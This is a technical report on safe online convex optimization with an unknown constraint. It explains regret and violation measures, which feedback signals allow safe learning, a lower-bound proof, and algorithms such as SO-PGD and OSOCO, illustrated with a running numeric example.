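# What a safe online learner observes about an unknown constraint: noisy values, gradients and safe-or-unsafe labels

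## The setting: acting under a constraint that has to be learned

Online learning is the study of decisions made in rounds. In each round, a learner picks an action, suffers a loss and finds out something about that loss. In the standard setting, the learner knows from the start which actions it may take. In safe online learning, the learner doesn't know exactly where the limit on its actions lies, and it has to learn more about that limit while staying within it.

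*Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints* (Chaudhary and Kalathil, 2021) gives the example of managing demand on a power grid. The operator must not push a line past its permitted flow, but typically does not know the line parameters that determine which actions would do so. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) gives the example of a robot whose payload weight may be unknown.

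### One round of play

There are T rounds and a known set of possible actions. There is also a function g, which the learner does not know. An action x is safe when its constraint value g(x) is at most zero. Round t goes like this:

1. The learner plays an action x_t.
2. It suffers the loss f_t(x_t) and receives some information about the loss function f_t.
3. It receives a signal about g.

The learner commits to x_t before either piece of information arrives. In much of this literature, an adversary picks the loss functions and may react to the learner's earlier actions. The constraint usually stays the same, though some authors let it vary. Sridharan and Yoo also show the learner a context before each action, and the constraint may depend on that context. Sign conventions differ between papers. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), for instance, counts an action as safe when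 g(x) ≥ 0.

In the example used throughout this report, the actions are the numbers from 0 to 2. The loss is −x in every round, so larger actions are better. The constraint is a·x ≤ 1, so the constraint value is g(x) = a·x − 1. The true a is 1, but at the start the learner knows only that a ≤ 2.

With a = 1, the safe actions run from 0 to 1, and the best is 1, with a loss of −1 per round. The learner cannot play 1 at the start, because under a = 2 that action would have a constraint value of +1. In the worst case a·x equals 2x, which is at most 1 whenever x ≤ 0.5, so the learner can certify every action up to 0.5 before it has seen any data. The actions between 0.5 and 1 are also safe, but the learner cannot know that yet.

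### Regret and violation

Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action that satisfies the constraint:

Regret = Σ f_t(x_t) − min Σ f_t(x), with the minimum over actions x such that g(x) ≤ 0.

The comparison action is chosen in hindsight and with knowledge of g, but it must be the same in every round. An algorithm is usually expected, at a minimum, to have regret that tends to zero when divided by T as T grows, so that on average the learner does about as well as that fixed action.

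Hard violation adds up the positive parts of the constraint values, Σ max(g(x_t), 0). A round with room to spare contributes zero to this sum, not a negative number, so it cannot pay for an unsafe round. Here are three rounds of the running example:

| Round | Action | Loss | Constraint value | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | yes |
| 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 | no |
| 3 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | yes |
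| Total | | −3.0 | 0 | |

Playing 1 in all three rounds would also have cost −3, so the learner's regret is zero. Its signed constraint values also sum to zero, even though it broke the constraint in round 2 and has a hard violation of 0.5. A learner that played 0.5 in all three rounds would have a hard violation of zero and a regret of 1.5. Regret can even be negative. If the first learner had played 1.4 in the last round, its regret would have been −0.4, but its hard violation would have increased by 0.4. A regret figure therefore means little unless we also know how much the learner violated the constraint.

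Many papers bound the signed total instead, under the name of long-term or cumulative constraints. Hutchinson and Alizadeh (2025), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps*, set the two kinds of promise side by side: a signed total of at most zero, against g(x_t) ≤ 0 in every round. The gap between them can be as wide as one likes. Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, gives the alternating sequence −1, +1, −1, +1, whose total after an even number T of rounds is zero while its hard violation is T/2. The vocabulary does not help here. As Aggarwal points out, several papers use the abbreviation CCV, for cumulative constraint violation, for the sum of positive parts, whereas he uses it for the positive part of the final total. (He also studies a measure in between, budget violation, for resources where later savings can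 repay an overspend.)

Per-round safety requires every action the learner plays to be safe, either with certainty or with at least a given probability. Hutchinson and Alizadeh, in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with First-order Feedback*, prove safety with certainty for a learner that sees the constraint without noise. For noisy observations, Chaudhary and Kalathil require a probability of at least 1 − δ that all T actions are safe. This is stronger than requiring each action to be safe with that probability. If each round taken alone were safe with probability 95%, a run of a thousand rounds could still contain about fifty unsafe ones.

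A weaker guarantee requires only that the expected constraint value in each round stay within the limit. *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh, 2024) gives results of this kind as well as results that hold with high probability. In the running example, a learner that tosses a fair coin between 0.5 and 1.5 meets the weaker standard because its expected constraint value is exactly zero. It also plays an unsafe action in about half the rounds, so the standard does not ensure useful per-round safety. *Long-term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2024) similarly objects that a learner can satisfy constraints on average and still take many unsafe actions while it learns.

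### Why the learner needs a safe place to start

In round 1 the learner has no data, so it cannot rule out any candidate constraint. If each action is unsafe under at least one of them, no algorithm can guarantee safety from the first round. Sridharan and Yoo therefore assume an initial set of actions that is safe under every candidate constraint.

Sometimes prior knowledge supplies such a set, as the bound a ≤ 2 does in the example. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) uses the general version. Its constraint is μᵀBx ≤ c, where B and c > 0 are known. The vector μ is unknown, but its length is known to be at most S. Every action with ‖Bx‖ ≤ c/S is therefore safe whatever μ is. With S = 2, c = 1 and B = 1, the limit c/S is 0.5, as in the example.

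In other cases, the safe starting point comes from practice. Chaudhary and Kalathil argue that a real system usually has a conservative baseline action already in use, along with plenty of data on how it behaves. In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) give the example of a cleaning robot, for which "don't move" could be the safe action. They suggest that in other problems the learner might end the episode early or hand control to an expert. The choice depends on the problem, since standing still would be unsafe for a car on a motorway.

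Many algorithms need a safe starting action with a margin, meaning that it satisfies the constraint strictly and by a known amount. In the example, the action 0 has constraint value −1 for every a, so its margin is 1. In the setting of their 2025 paper, Hutchinson and Alizadeh guarantee safety in every round only if the learner knows a strictly safe point. Without one, they guarantee safety only after an initial stretch of rounds. Their algorithm for first-order feedback can start from any action that satisfies the constraint, even with no margin, but it relies on stronger assumptions about the shape of g.

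A safe starting action may not be informative. In the example, a learner that always plays 0 learns nothing about a, because the constraint value there is −1 whatever a is. Chaudhary and Kalathil face the same problem with baseline actions in general. They explore at random around the baseline, with perturbations small enough that the margin keeps the actions safe, and allowing this exploration is a large part of the margin's purpose.

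### The pessimistic set and the optimistic set

At any point in the game some constraint functions are still consistent with what the learner has seen and others are not. Sridharan and Yoo build two sets of actions from the functions that remain, and most of the work in this area uses some version of them. The pessimistic set contains the actions that are safe under every remaining function. The optimistic set contains the actions that are safe under at least one. If F_t is the collection of remaining functions at round t, then

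pessimistic set P_t = all x for which the largest value of f(x), over f in F_t, is at most 0;

optimistic set O_t = all x for which the smallest value of f(x), over f in F_t, is at most 0.

As long as the true constraint is in F_t, every action in the pessimistic set P_t is safe, and every safe action is in the optimistic set O_t. At the start of the running example, P_t runs from 0 to 0.5, and O_t is the whole range from 0 to 2, since even the action 2 would be safe if a were 0.5. If data later narrow a to between 0.8 and 1.25, P_t runs from 0 to 1/1.25 = 0.8, and O_t runs from 0 to 1/0.8 = 1.25. The true boundary, at 1, lies between those two upper limits.

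To be safe in every round, a learner plays only actions from the pessimistic set. Chaudhary and Kalathil's algorithm uses that set alone. Several later algorithms also use the optimistic set, because it contains the best safe action even when the pessimistic set does not. They pick a promising target in the optimistic set, pull it back into the pessimistic set, and play the result. In the example, the target would be 1.25 and the action 0.8.

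All of this holds only if the true constraint is among the candidates, which Bennett and colleagues explicitly assume. If the true a in the example were 2.5, the action 0.5 would have a constraint value of +0.25, and the learner would violate the constraint by taking an action it had supposedly proved safe. Noise adds another source of error. With noisy data, a candidate counts as consistent if it lies within the error band that the noise allows, and that band can exclude the true constraint. The δ in the high-probability guarantees accounts for this possibility.

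### What the learner may see of the constraint

Whether the two sets get closer to each other, and how fast, depends on the signal in step 3 of the protocol. The table shows what each signal would look like in the running example if the learner played 0.5, where the true constraint value is −0.5. The applications are plausible cases, not reports of deployed systems.

| Signal | What the learner observes | In the example, at 0.5 | Plausible application |
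|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy value | g(x_t) plus a zero-mean random error | a reading near −0.5, say −0.43 | radio-network settings, with a sample of users to estimate how many have adequate reception |
| Value with gradient | g(x_t) and the gradient of g there | −0.5, and a slope of 1 | an industrial process whose model returns a load and its sensitivity to the controls |
| Several values | g at several actions in one round | −0.5 at 0.5, and −0.51 at 0.49 | parallel production units running at neighbouring settings |
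| Exact label | the truth: safe or unsafe | "safe" | an owner marking a cleaning robot's moves |
| Random label | safe or unsafe, with a probability that depends on g(x_t) | "unsafe" about 38% of the time | patients who do or do not report a side effect at a given dose |
| No direct signal | nothing about g except what the loss gives away | the loss, −0.5 | pricing electricity demand, where one unknown customer response drives both cost and grid load |

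Noisy values are the usual assumption for linear constraints. Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh let the learner observe A·x_t plus noise, with the matrix A unknown and the limit b known, so subtracting b gives a noisy constraint value. Usmanova (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, writes that in manufacturing or robotics one often gets noisy information on how close one is to violating a constraint, and no advance list of safe inputs.

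A value together with its gradient is called first-order feedback, and it may be exact or noisy. When gradients are unavailable, extra measurements can replace them. *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Multi-Point Feedback* (Hutchinson and Alizadeh, 2024) allows d + 1 measurements per round in a d-dimensional problem. Each measurement is an action the learner actually takes, so all d + 1 points must be safe. The second point in the table is 0.49 rather than 0.51 because a learner that knows only that a ≤ 2 can't be sure 0.51 is safe.

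Labels suit a human judge, who can say that a move was dangerous but would struggle to put a number on it. In Bennett and colleagues' model, the person supplies labels between episodes, and the robot may ask about any action in a situation it has already met, including actions it did not take. This makes more information available than bandit feedback, which covers only the action the learner played.

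The 38% in the row for random labels comes from a logistic model, in which the probability of the label "unsafe" is 1/(1 + e^(−g(x))). Sridharan and Yoo use a model of this type as one of their examples. At the boundary, where g(x) = 0, the two labels are equally likely, and "unsafe" becomes more likely as the constraint value rises. A single label gives very little information, and a safe action can be labelled "unsafe".

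A learner that gets no direct signal about the constraint can learn about it only if the loss is linked to it. In the setting of Amani and colleagues, the learner never observes a constraint value, but the vector μ that sets the constraint also sets the expected loss, so noisy losses carry information about both. The running example has no such link. Its loss is −x whatever the value of a, so a learner that saw only losses would stay at 0.5 forever. This is the clearest case of a signal that cannot support safe learning, but not the only one.

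### The signal about the loss is a separate matter

Step 2 of the protocol has its own range of possibilities, and authors combine them with the constraint signals in almost every way. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026), on a learner that chooses among finitely many options, is careful to say for losses and for constraints separately whether the learner sees the whole function or only the value of the option it picked. Elsewhere the reader has to dig the combination out of the problem set-up:

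| Work | Signal about the loss | Signal about the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and Kalathil | value and gradient at the action | noisy value |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | the whole function | noisy value |
| Sridharan and Yoo | the whole function | noisy value or random label |
| Hutchinson and Alizadeh, first-order feedback | gradient at the action | exact value and gradient |
| Hutchinson and Alizadeh, multi-point feedback | values at d + 1 actions | exact values at the same actions |
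| Aggarwal | noisy gradient | noisy value and noisy gradient |
| Amani and colleagues | noisy value | none |

A learner can do well on the loss with gradients alone, because adding a constant to a loss function changes every action's total by the same amount and leaves regret unchanged. Adding a constant to the constraint function also leaves its gradient unchanged but, as Aggarwal notes, it changes which actions are safe. In the running example, the slope of g is 1 whether the constraint is x ≤ 1 or x ≤ 0.6, so a learner that knew only the slope could not tell whether 0.8 was safe.

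"Noisy feedback" in a title or an abstract may refer to feedback on the loss or on the constraint. Two algorithms with the same constraint signal may still face problems of different difficulty, because one of them observes far more of the loss. In the running example, the learner can know that the loss is −x in every round, so any regret it suffers while playing safely comes from not knowing a.

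## Checking whether a signal can support safety in every round

A learner that has to be safe in every round can gather data only at actions it already knows to be safe. If the signal at those actions looks the same whichever constraint is true, no algorithm will get beyond them. A designer can check for this on paper before choosing an algorithm:

1. Pick two constraints that the learner considers possible and that have different best safe actions.
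2. Find the actions that are safe under both.
3. At each of these actions, compare what the learner would observe under one constraint with what it would observe under the other.

If two constraints in the class give observations with the same distribution at every action that is safe under both, the signal fails the check, and requiring safety in every round forces regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. To pass, a signal must distinguish every pair of constraints in the class using only actions that are safe under both.

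Step 3 covers everything the learner observes, including the loss. In the setting of Amani and colleagues, one unknown vector determines both the constraint and the average loss. Losses alone pass Step 3 in that setting if the learner may take small actions in every direction, because any two different vectors then give different average losses at some action that is safe under both. Losses alone fail Step 3 in the running example.

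### The proof, with exact labels

Suppose the learner in the running example sees an exact label for the action it plays. Compare a = 1, where the best safe action is 1, with a = 2, where it is 0.5. The actions from 0 to 0.5 are safe in both cases, so they are labelled "safe" in both. The signal fails the check because these labels can't distinguish the two cases. This forces linear regret, which can be proved in a few lines without relying on any published theorem.

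Suppose a learner is safe in all T rounds with probability at least 1 − δ when a = 2, and we run it once with a = 2 and once with a = 1, using the same coin tosses if it randomises. It plays the same action in round 1 of both runs. As long as its actions stay at or below 0.5, it gets the label "safe" and the same losses in both runs, so its next action is also the same. If it ever goes above 0.5, it therefore first does so in the same round of both runs. With a = 2 that action is unsafe, so this happens with probability at most δ. Hence the learner also stays at or below 0.5 for all T rounds with probability at least 1 − δ when a = 1, although every action up to 1 is then safe.

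Now count the cost when a = 1. The best safe action has a loss of −1, so a round at action x adds 1 − x to the regret. That is at least 0.5 whenever x ≤ 0.5. In the remaining runs the learner could play 2, which adds −1 per round, and no action adds less. Therefore

expected regret ≥ 0.5(1 − δ)T − δT.

For T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 475 − 50 = 425. It grows with T for every δ below 1/3.

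No better bound is possible under these assumptions. A learner could decide at the start, with probability 5%, to play 2 in every round, and otherwise play 0.5 in every round. It meets the 95% safety requirement under both constraints, and its expected regret when a = 1 is exactly 425. A more sensible gamble is to play 1 in the first round with probability 5% and keep playing 1 if the label is "safe". That learner never breaks the constraint when a = 1, and its expected regret is 475. The first learner's regret is 50 lower only because it sometimes breaks the constraint. In both cases, using the permitted failure probability reduces expected regret very little.

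The argument depends little on the details of the example. If an action is safe under both constraints, its exact label is "safe" under both, so the learner cannot use that label to distinguish them. A learner that plays only actions it has certified as safe already knows what each label will be. Exact labels of played actions therefore fail for every pair of constraints with different best safe actions, whatever the shape of the constraints and however long the learner plays.

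The same proof works for random signals, with matching distributions in place of matching labels. If neither safe set contains the other, δ becomes 2δ, because the first action outside their intersection is unsafe under at least one of the two constraints, and each case has probability at most δ. The 0.5 becomes the smallest amount by which any action in the intersection falls short of the best safe action, under whichever constraint has its best safe action outside the intersection.

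Sridharan and Yoo prove a similar result for constraint values. They consider a set of safe actions where even perfect knowledge of the constraint values on the set does not certify any action outside it, and where every action is worse than the best safe action by at least c*. They conclude that a safe learner has regret of at least c*T. Their version can use a different rival constraint for each action outside the set, whereas the two-constraint test uses one rival for all of them. Their bound does not include δ, although their learner only has to be safe with high probability. The gambling learners above show that c*T lower-bounds the regret on runs where the learner stays inside the set, not the average regret over all runs.

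Both results have a counterpart in partial monitoring, the theory of learners that observe feedback instead of their losses. A partial-monitoring problem is globally observable if the learner can work out the difference in loss between competing actions from the feedback. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) defines this property through a function that recovers the difference and can use feedback from all actions. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) calls problems without this property "hopeless" because their worst-case regret is linear.

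Safety makes the condition harder to meet, because the learner may not try every action. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* gives the example of a seller who names a price and sees only whether the customer buys. The seller can learn from this signal by sometimes asking too much and losing the sale, but a seller who must never ask too much will see a sale every time and learn nothing from it.

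### Gradients without values

Suppose the constraint is x ≤ θ with θ unknown, so g(x) = x − θ. The gradient of g is 1 at every action for every θ, so it does not distinguish θ = 1 from θ = 0.5. The safe sets for these two values are the same as for a = 1 and a = 2, so the proof above applies unchanged and gives the same floor of 425.

This failure is worse than that of exact labels. With exact labels, playing action 1 once would show whether a is 1 or 2. A learner that sees only gradients gets the same gradient, 1, at unsafe actions too, so it could break the constraint in every round and still not find θ.

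In the earlier constraint a·x ≤ 1, the learner knows the limit. The gradient of g(x) = a·x − 1 is a, so one exact gradient reveals the whole constraint. The learner plays 0.5 in round 1, learns that a = 1 and plays 1 from then on. Its total regret is 0.5 for any T. The constraint value at 0 is uninformative, but playing 0 in round 1 would also have revealed a, because the gradient there is still a.

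Gradients don't determine the constant added to a constraint. The learner knows this constant in the second case, because g(0) = −1, but not in the first. A designer who plans to rely on gradients should therefore check whether the constraint value is known, or can be measured, at some action. Aggarwal uses pairs of constraints that differ only by a constant to show how much difficulty the unknown constant causes on its own when the learner receives exact gradients and noisy values.

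### Noisy values and random labels

A noisy value has mean a·x − 1 at action x. For any two different values of a, such as 1 and 2, these means differ at every action except 0. Actions up to 0.5 are safe under every possible value of a, so noisy values pass this check. This holds for any zero-mean noise, as long as the constraint stays fixed. Aggarwal shows that a constraint that shifts at random between rounds can produce the same readings as a fixed constraint observed with noise.

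Random labels also pass when their probabilities depend on the constraint value. Under the logistic model, the label at 0.5 is "unsafe" 38% of the time if a = 1 and 50% of the time if a = 2. Exact labels fail because they are the same for every safe action, however close it is to the limit, whereas the error rate of random labels changes with that distance.

The table gives the signals at the action 0.5, which is safe under both constraints of each pair.

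| Signal | Looser constraint | Tighter constraint | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact label, a = 1 or 2 | "safe" | "safe" | fails |
| Loss only, a = 1 or 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | fails |
| Gradient only, θ = 1 or 0.5 | 1 | 1 | fails |
| Gradient with known limit, a = 1 or 2 | 1 | 2 | passes |
| Noisy value, a = 1 or 2 | mean −0.5 | mean 0 | passes |
| Random label, a = 1 or 2 | "unsafe" 38% of the time | "unsafe" 50% of the time | passes |

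The test can also reveal less obvious failures. For problems with several constraints, Sridharan and Yoo suggest a signal that only identifies one constraint in each round. Constraint i is selected with probability proportional to e^(f_i), where f_i is its value at the action played, so the most violated constraint is the most likely to be selected. They write that this limited feedback is enough for regret bounds.

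Suppose, however, that there are two constraints and both are a·x ≤ 1. Their values are equal at every action, so each comes up half the time whether a is 1 or 2, and the signal can't distinguish the two cases. In general, raising all the values by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. The suggestion needs either a class of constraints that excludes such pairs or a richer signal. For example, one could add the answer "none" with a fixed weight of 1. At the action 0.5, "none" would come up 45% of the time if a = 1 and 33% if a = 2.

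### What a pass does not give

Passing this check does not determine how fast regret grows, which also depends on the algorithm. Chaudhary and Kalathil's learner and Sridharan and Yoo's learner both observe noisy values of linear constraints. The first explores before it exploits and has a regret bound of order T^(2/3), while the second explores and exploits in the same rounds and has a bound of order √T. For T = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, these bounds are about 100 and 32.

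Partial monitoring has a similar split. According to *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making*, the best possible regret rate for finitely many actions is T^(2/3) when the learner must incur a constant regret in each round it uses to gather information, and √T when that regret shrinks as its estimates improve. A complete classification for a continuous range of actions, as in the running example, is still open.

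A signal can pass this test even if the learner doesn't have time to tell two constraints apart. Suppose the actions run from 0 to 1, the loss is −x, and the constraint is either 0.01·x ≤ 0, which makes only 0 safe, or 0.01·(x − 1) ≤ 0, which makes every action safe. The learner can start at 0, but it has no known margin there, because the constraint value is 0 in the first case and −0.01 in the second. Noisy readings pass the test because these values differ. But with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, the learner needs about 27,000 readings at 0 to tell the cases apart with a 5% chance of error either way. If it has 1,000 rounds and must stay safe, it will spend nearly all of them at 0, and it loses 1 in each of those rounds if every action was safe. In the running example, the learner needs only 11 readings at 0.5 to tell a = 1 from a = 2 with the same noise and chance of error.

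Sridharan and Yoo quantify this for problems with finitely many actions by assuming that any two candidate constraints differ by at least Δ₀ at some action in the initial safe set. The part of their regret bound that comes from learning the constraint grows like 1/Δ₀. In the case just described, Δ₀ is 0.01, and for a = 1 against a = 2 it is 0.5. If the candidates can be arbitrarily close together, as when a may be any number up to 2, no positive Δ₀ satisfies this assumption, and the proof has to use the shape of the constraint instead.

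A signal that passes the check can also fail it when the margin is removed. If the limit in the running example is 0 instead of 1, the constraint becomes a·x ≤ 0. When a and x both range from −1 to 1, the only action that is safe for every a is 0, and the constraint value there is always 0. Even exact values then fail the check, because they cannot distinguish a = 1 from a = −1. Sridharan and Yoo use this example, in any number of dimensions, to show that a simple class of constraints and a good regression method are not enough for safe learning. A claim that noisy values support safety must therefore specify the class of constraints and the starting set.

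The test compares constraints two at a time, so it does not check whether the learner has a starting action that is safe under all of them. For example, there may be three actions and three candidate constraints, each of which forbids a different action. Any two candidates then share a safe action, and the signal from that action may well distinguish them, but no first action is safe under all three.

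### When a signal fails

One solution is to let the learner ask about actions it does not play, so that the signal is no longer restricted to actions safe under both constraints. In the running example, the learner asks about the action 1, and the answer is "safe" if a = 1 and "unsafe" if a = 2. Bennett and colleagues' algorithm for exact labels relies on such questions. They also note that labels on both sides of a boundary still leave everything between the nearest "safe" and the nearest "unsafe" action uncertain, whereas noisy values of a linear function let the learner extrapolate. This solution also requires someone who can judge an action without seeing it carried out.

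The learner can also ask what to do instead of asking for a label. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call the problem "hopeless" for an agent that can learn only by trying actions. They let the agent ask a mentor, who shows the action he or she would take. The agent never observes how close it came to catastrophe. Its regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe over all T rounds minus the agent's.

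A mentor alone does not solve the problem. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of requests grows more slowly than T, the worst-case expected regret tends to 1, so the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. They divide the possible situations into more sections than the agent makes requests, so that an answer in one section doesn't help in another. The agent has to guess in any section where it makes no request, for the same reason that the learner above can't tell a = 1 from a = 2. Each wrong guess adds a small risk, and these risks add up over T rounds.

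The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, and that advice for one situation carries over to similar ones. The agent then asks for help in unfamiliar situations, and both its regret and its rate of requests tend to zero. But the request rate falls slowly. If a single number describes each situation, the bound on requests over T rounds is of order T^(5/6), or about 100,000 in a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten numbers it is about 720,000. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent uses the same rule, following a base algorithm in familiar states and asking for help in others.

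If nobody can answer questions, the designer may have to tolerate some failures. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that chooses among finitely many options and sees only whether each choice caused damage. In the paper's strictest setting, safe options never cause damage, and the learner drops any option the first time it causes damage, so it never drops a safe one. The expected number of times it picks an unsafe option is at most the sum of 1/μ over the unsafe options, where μ is an option's probability of causing damage.

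With three unsafe options that cause damage 50%, 10% and 1% of the time, the bound is 2 + 10 + 100 = 112 picks, of which at most three cause damage. The option that causes damage least often accounts for 100 of the 112. Whether this is acceptable depends on how severe a single instance of damage is, and it is not acceptable when the harm is irreversible.

A designer can also give up per-round safety and limit only the signed total of the constraint values. Sridharan and Yoo show that the learner can then play directly from the optimistic set and no longer needs the problematic condition on the initial safe set described above. This change doesn't help a learner that observes only gradients, because it still can't find the missing constant.

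Gradients can support safety in every round if an added assumption or measurement removes one constraint of each offending pair from the class. Knowing the constraint value at a single action did this for a·x ≤ 1. For curved constraints, Hutchinson and Alizadeh assume known bounds on the curvature and a starting action with a known margin, and in their multi-point setting they add exact values at several neighbouring actions. For exact labels about played actions, no added assumption or measurement is enough unless it identifies the best safe action before the first round.

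## Using noisy values of a fixed linear constraint

A learner that sees noisy values of a linear constraint can use readings at small actions to estimate the constraint's value at larger ones. For example, if readings at 0.5 suggest a slope near 1, the learner can calculate the approximate constraint value at 0.9 without ever having played that action. An algorithm has to use such readings to certify a set of actions as safe, and choose actions whose readings enlarge that set.

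In the setting of Hutchinson and colleagues, an action x_t is a vector with d coordinates, and the learner sees

y_t = A·x_t + ε_t.

The unknown matrix A has n rows, one per constraint, and an action x is safe when a_i·x ≤ b_i for every row a_i. The learner knows the limits b_i, which are all positive, and knows that no row has norm greater than S. The noise ε_t has mean zero given the past, and its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation ρ. The action 0 is available and satisfies constraint i with margin b_i, because A·0 = 0. If the known safe action is some other point and the learner knows the constraint values there, it can shift the coordinates so that this point becomes 0.

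In the running example, d, n and b are all 1, and S is 2. Suppose the readings have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1.

### From readings to certified actions

Before round t, the learner estimates A by regularised least squares:

V_t = λI + Σ x_s·x_sᵀ and Â_t = (Σ y_s·x_sᵀ)·V_t⁻¹,

where both sums run over the earlier rounds. V_t records how far and how often the learner has played in each direction. The constant λ > 0 makes V_t invertible even before there are any data, but it also pulls the estimate towards zero.

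The error of the estimate depends on the action. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every round, every action and every row at once:

|â_i·x − a_i·x| ≤ β_t·‖x‖_V, where ‖x‖_V = √(xᵀ·V_t⁻¹·x) and

β_t = ρ·√(d·log((1 + (t − 1)D²/λ)·n/δ)) + √λ·S.

Here D is twice the length of the longest action. Chaudhary and Kalathil use essentially the same bound, and both papers take it from Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011). The factor ‖x‖_V is small in directions the learner has played often. After 100 readings at (0.5, 0) and one at (0, 0.5), with noise of 0.1, the standard error is 0.02 for the constraint's first coefficient and 0.2 for its second.

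The two sets follow directly:

pessimistic set P_t = all x with â_i·x + β_t·‖x‖_V ≤ b_i for every i;

optimistic set O_t = all x with â_i·x − β_t·‖x‖_V ≤ b_i for every i.

In the running example, V_t is λ plus the sum of the squared actions. After 100 plays at 0.5 that sum is 25, so the standard error of the estimate of a, ignoring λ, is 0.1/√25 = 0.02. If the estimate is 1 and the learner allows two standard errors either way, the interval for a is 0.96 to 1.04. The pessimistic set then ends at 1/1.04 ≈ 0.96 and the optimistic set at 1/0.96 ≈ 1.04. With an estimate of 1.02, the learner would certify actions only up to 0.94. With an estimate of 0.95, which is off by two and a half standard errors, it would certify 1.01, which is unsafe.

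A two-standard-error interval misses the true value about 5% of the time at any single check, and a learner that checks every round has many chances to be wrong. The radius β_t covers all rounds together, but the resulting interval can be much wider. With δ = 0.05 and λ = 16, the value the regret theorem below uses for this example, β is about 8.3 after the same 100 plays, and the learner can certify actions only up to 0.53. Almost all of the 8.3 comes from the term √λ·S = 8, which allows for the pull towards zero.

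With λ = 0.01, the certified range would reach 0.90. The safety guarantee holds for any positive λ, but the regret proof as stated needs λ to be at least D². A small λ also makes the formula very cautious at the start. Before any data, it certifies only actions up to 0.27, although the bound a ≤ 2 already guarantees that actions up to 0.5 are safe. Letting the learner play any action that its prior knowledge certifies, even if the formula does not, fixes this.

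### Exploring first costs T^(2/3)

Chaudhary and Kalathil's algorithm, SO-PGD (safe online projected gradient descent), spends its first T₀ rounds exploring around the known safe action. It then computes the pessimistic set once and runs gradient descent inside it for the remaining rounds. Whenever a step leaves the set, the algorithm moves back to the nearest point in the set.

Exploration adds regret of order T₀, because the learner mostly ignores the loss during that time. Gradient descent adds regret of order √T. Using the pessimistic set in place of the true safe set adds the rest. The estimation error shrinks like 1/√T₀ and adds regret in nearly every round, for a total of order T/√T₀. Longer exploration increases the first term and decreases the last. They balance at T₀ = T^(2/3), where both are of order T^(2/3). In a game of a million rounds, the learner explores for 10,000.

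Chaudhary and Kalathil prove that, with high probability, the learner achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors and stays safe in every round. The constant in the bound depends on the shape of the safe set, and the theorem requires a minimum number of rounds. If everything else stays fixed, this minimum grows with the inverse sixth power of the margin, so halving the margin multiplies the minimum by 64.

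The schedule is wasteful in two ways. It explores every direction equally, including those that no loss function favours. It also never updates the pessimistic set after round T₀, although the later actions are larger and their readings more informative. In the running example, information grows with the square of the action, so one reading at 0.96 gives nearly as much information as four at 0.5.

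### OSOCO: choose a target, then scale it back

A learner that skips the exploration phase and minimises the loss over the pessimistic set from the start, updating the set in every round, is simpler but can get stuck. Suppose the constraint is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ ≤ 1 and the loss is −(x₁ + x₂). The learner has established that a₁ is 1.25 but knows only that a₂, which is actually 1, lies between 0.5 and 2. The best certified action is (0.8, 0), with a loss of −0.8, while (0, 0.5) gives only −0.5. The learner therefore keeps playing (0.8, 0), which gives it information only about a₁. It never discovers that (0, 1) is safe, and its loss in every round is 0.2 higher than it would be with that action.

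OSOCO (Optimistically Safe Online Convex Optimization), the algorithm of Hutchinson and colleagues, avoids this by choosing its direction from the optimistic set. In the example, a₂ could be as low as 0.5, which would make (0, 2) safe, with a loss of −2. The learner moves in that direction, but only to (0, 0.5), the farthest point it can certify as safe. With noise of 0.1, about three readings there are enough to show that the second coordinate is better, if the estimates match the true values and a margin of two standard errors suffices.

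The algorithm works in phases:

1. At the start of a phase, compute the estimate and both sets from all the data so far. Start a fresh copy of a base algorithm, an ordinary online learner that treats the optimistic set as its set of permitted actions.
2. In each round, take a target x̃_t from the base algorithm.
3. Find the largest γ_t between 0 and 1 for which γ_t·x̃_t is in the pessimistic set.
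4. Play x_t = γ_t·x̃_t, observe the loss function f_t and the reading y_t, and pass f_t to the base algorithm.
5. Add x_t·x_tᵀ to V_t. When the determinant of V_t exceeds twice its value at the start of the phase, begin a new phase.

The determinant measures how much the learner has learned across all directions combined. Starting a new phase only when it doubles limits the number of phases to at most 4d·log T. This matters because each new phase restarts the base algorithm, which loses its progress. In the running example, the determinant is V_t itself. With λ = 16 and 1,000 rounds, there are at most six phases as long as the actions are safe.

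After the 100 plays at 0.5, again ignoring λ, a target of 1.04 gives γ = 0.92 and an action of 0.96. The learner then needs only 28 plays at 0.96 to double what it learned from those 100 plays. If the estimate stays on target, the next phase certifies actions up to about 0.97.

### Why the scaling loss adds up to order √T

OSOCO's regret consists of the regret the learner would have had if it had played the targets, plus the extra loss from scaling them back for safety.

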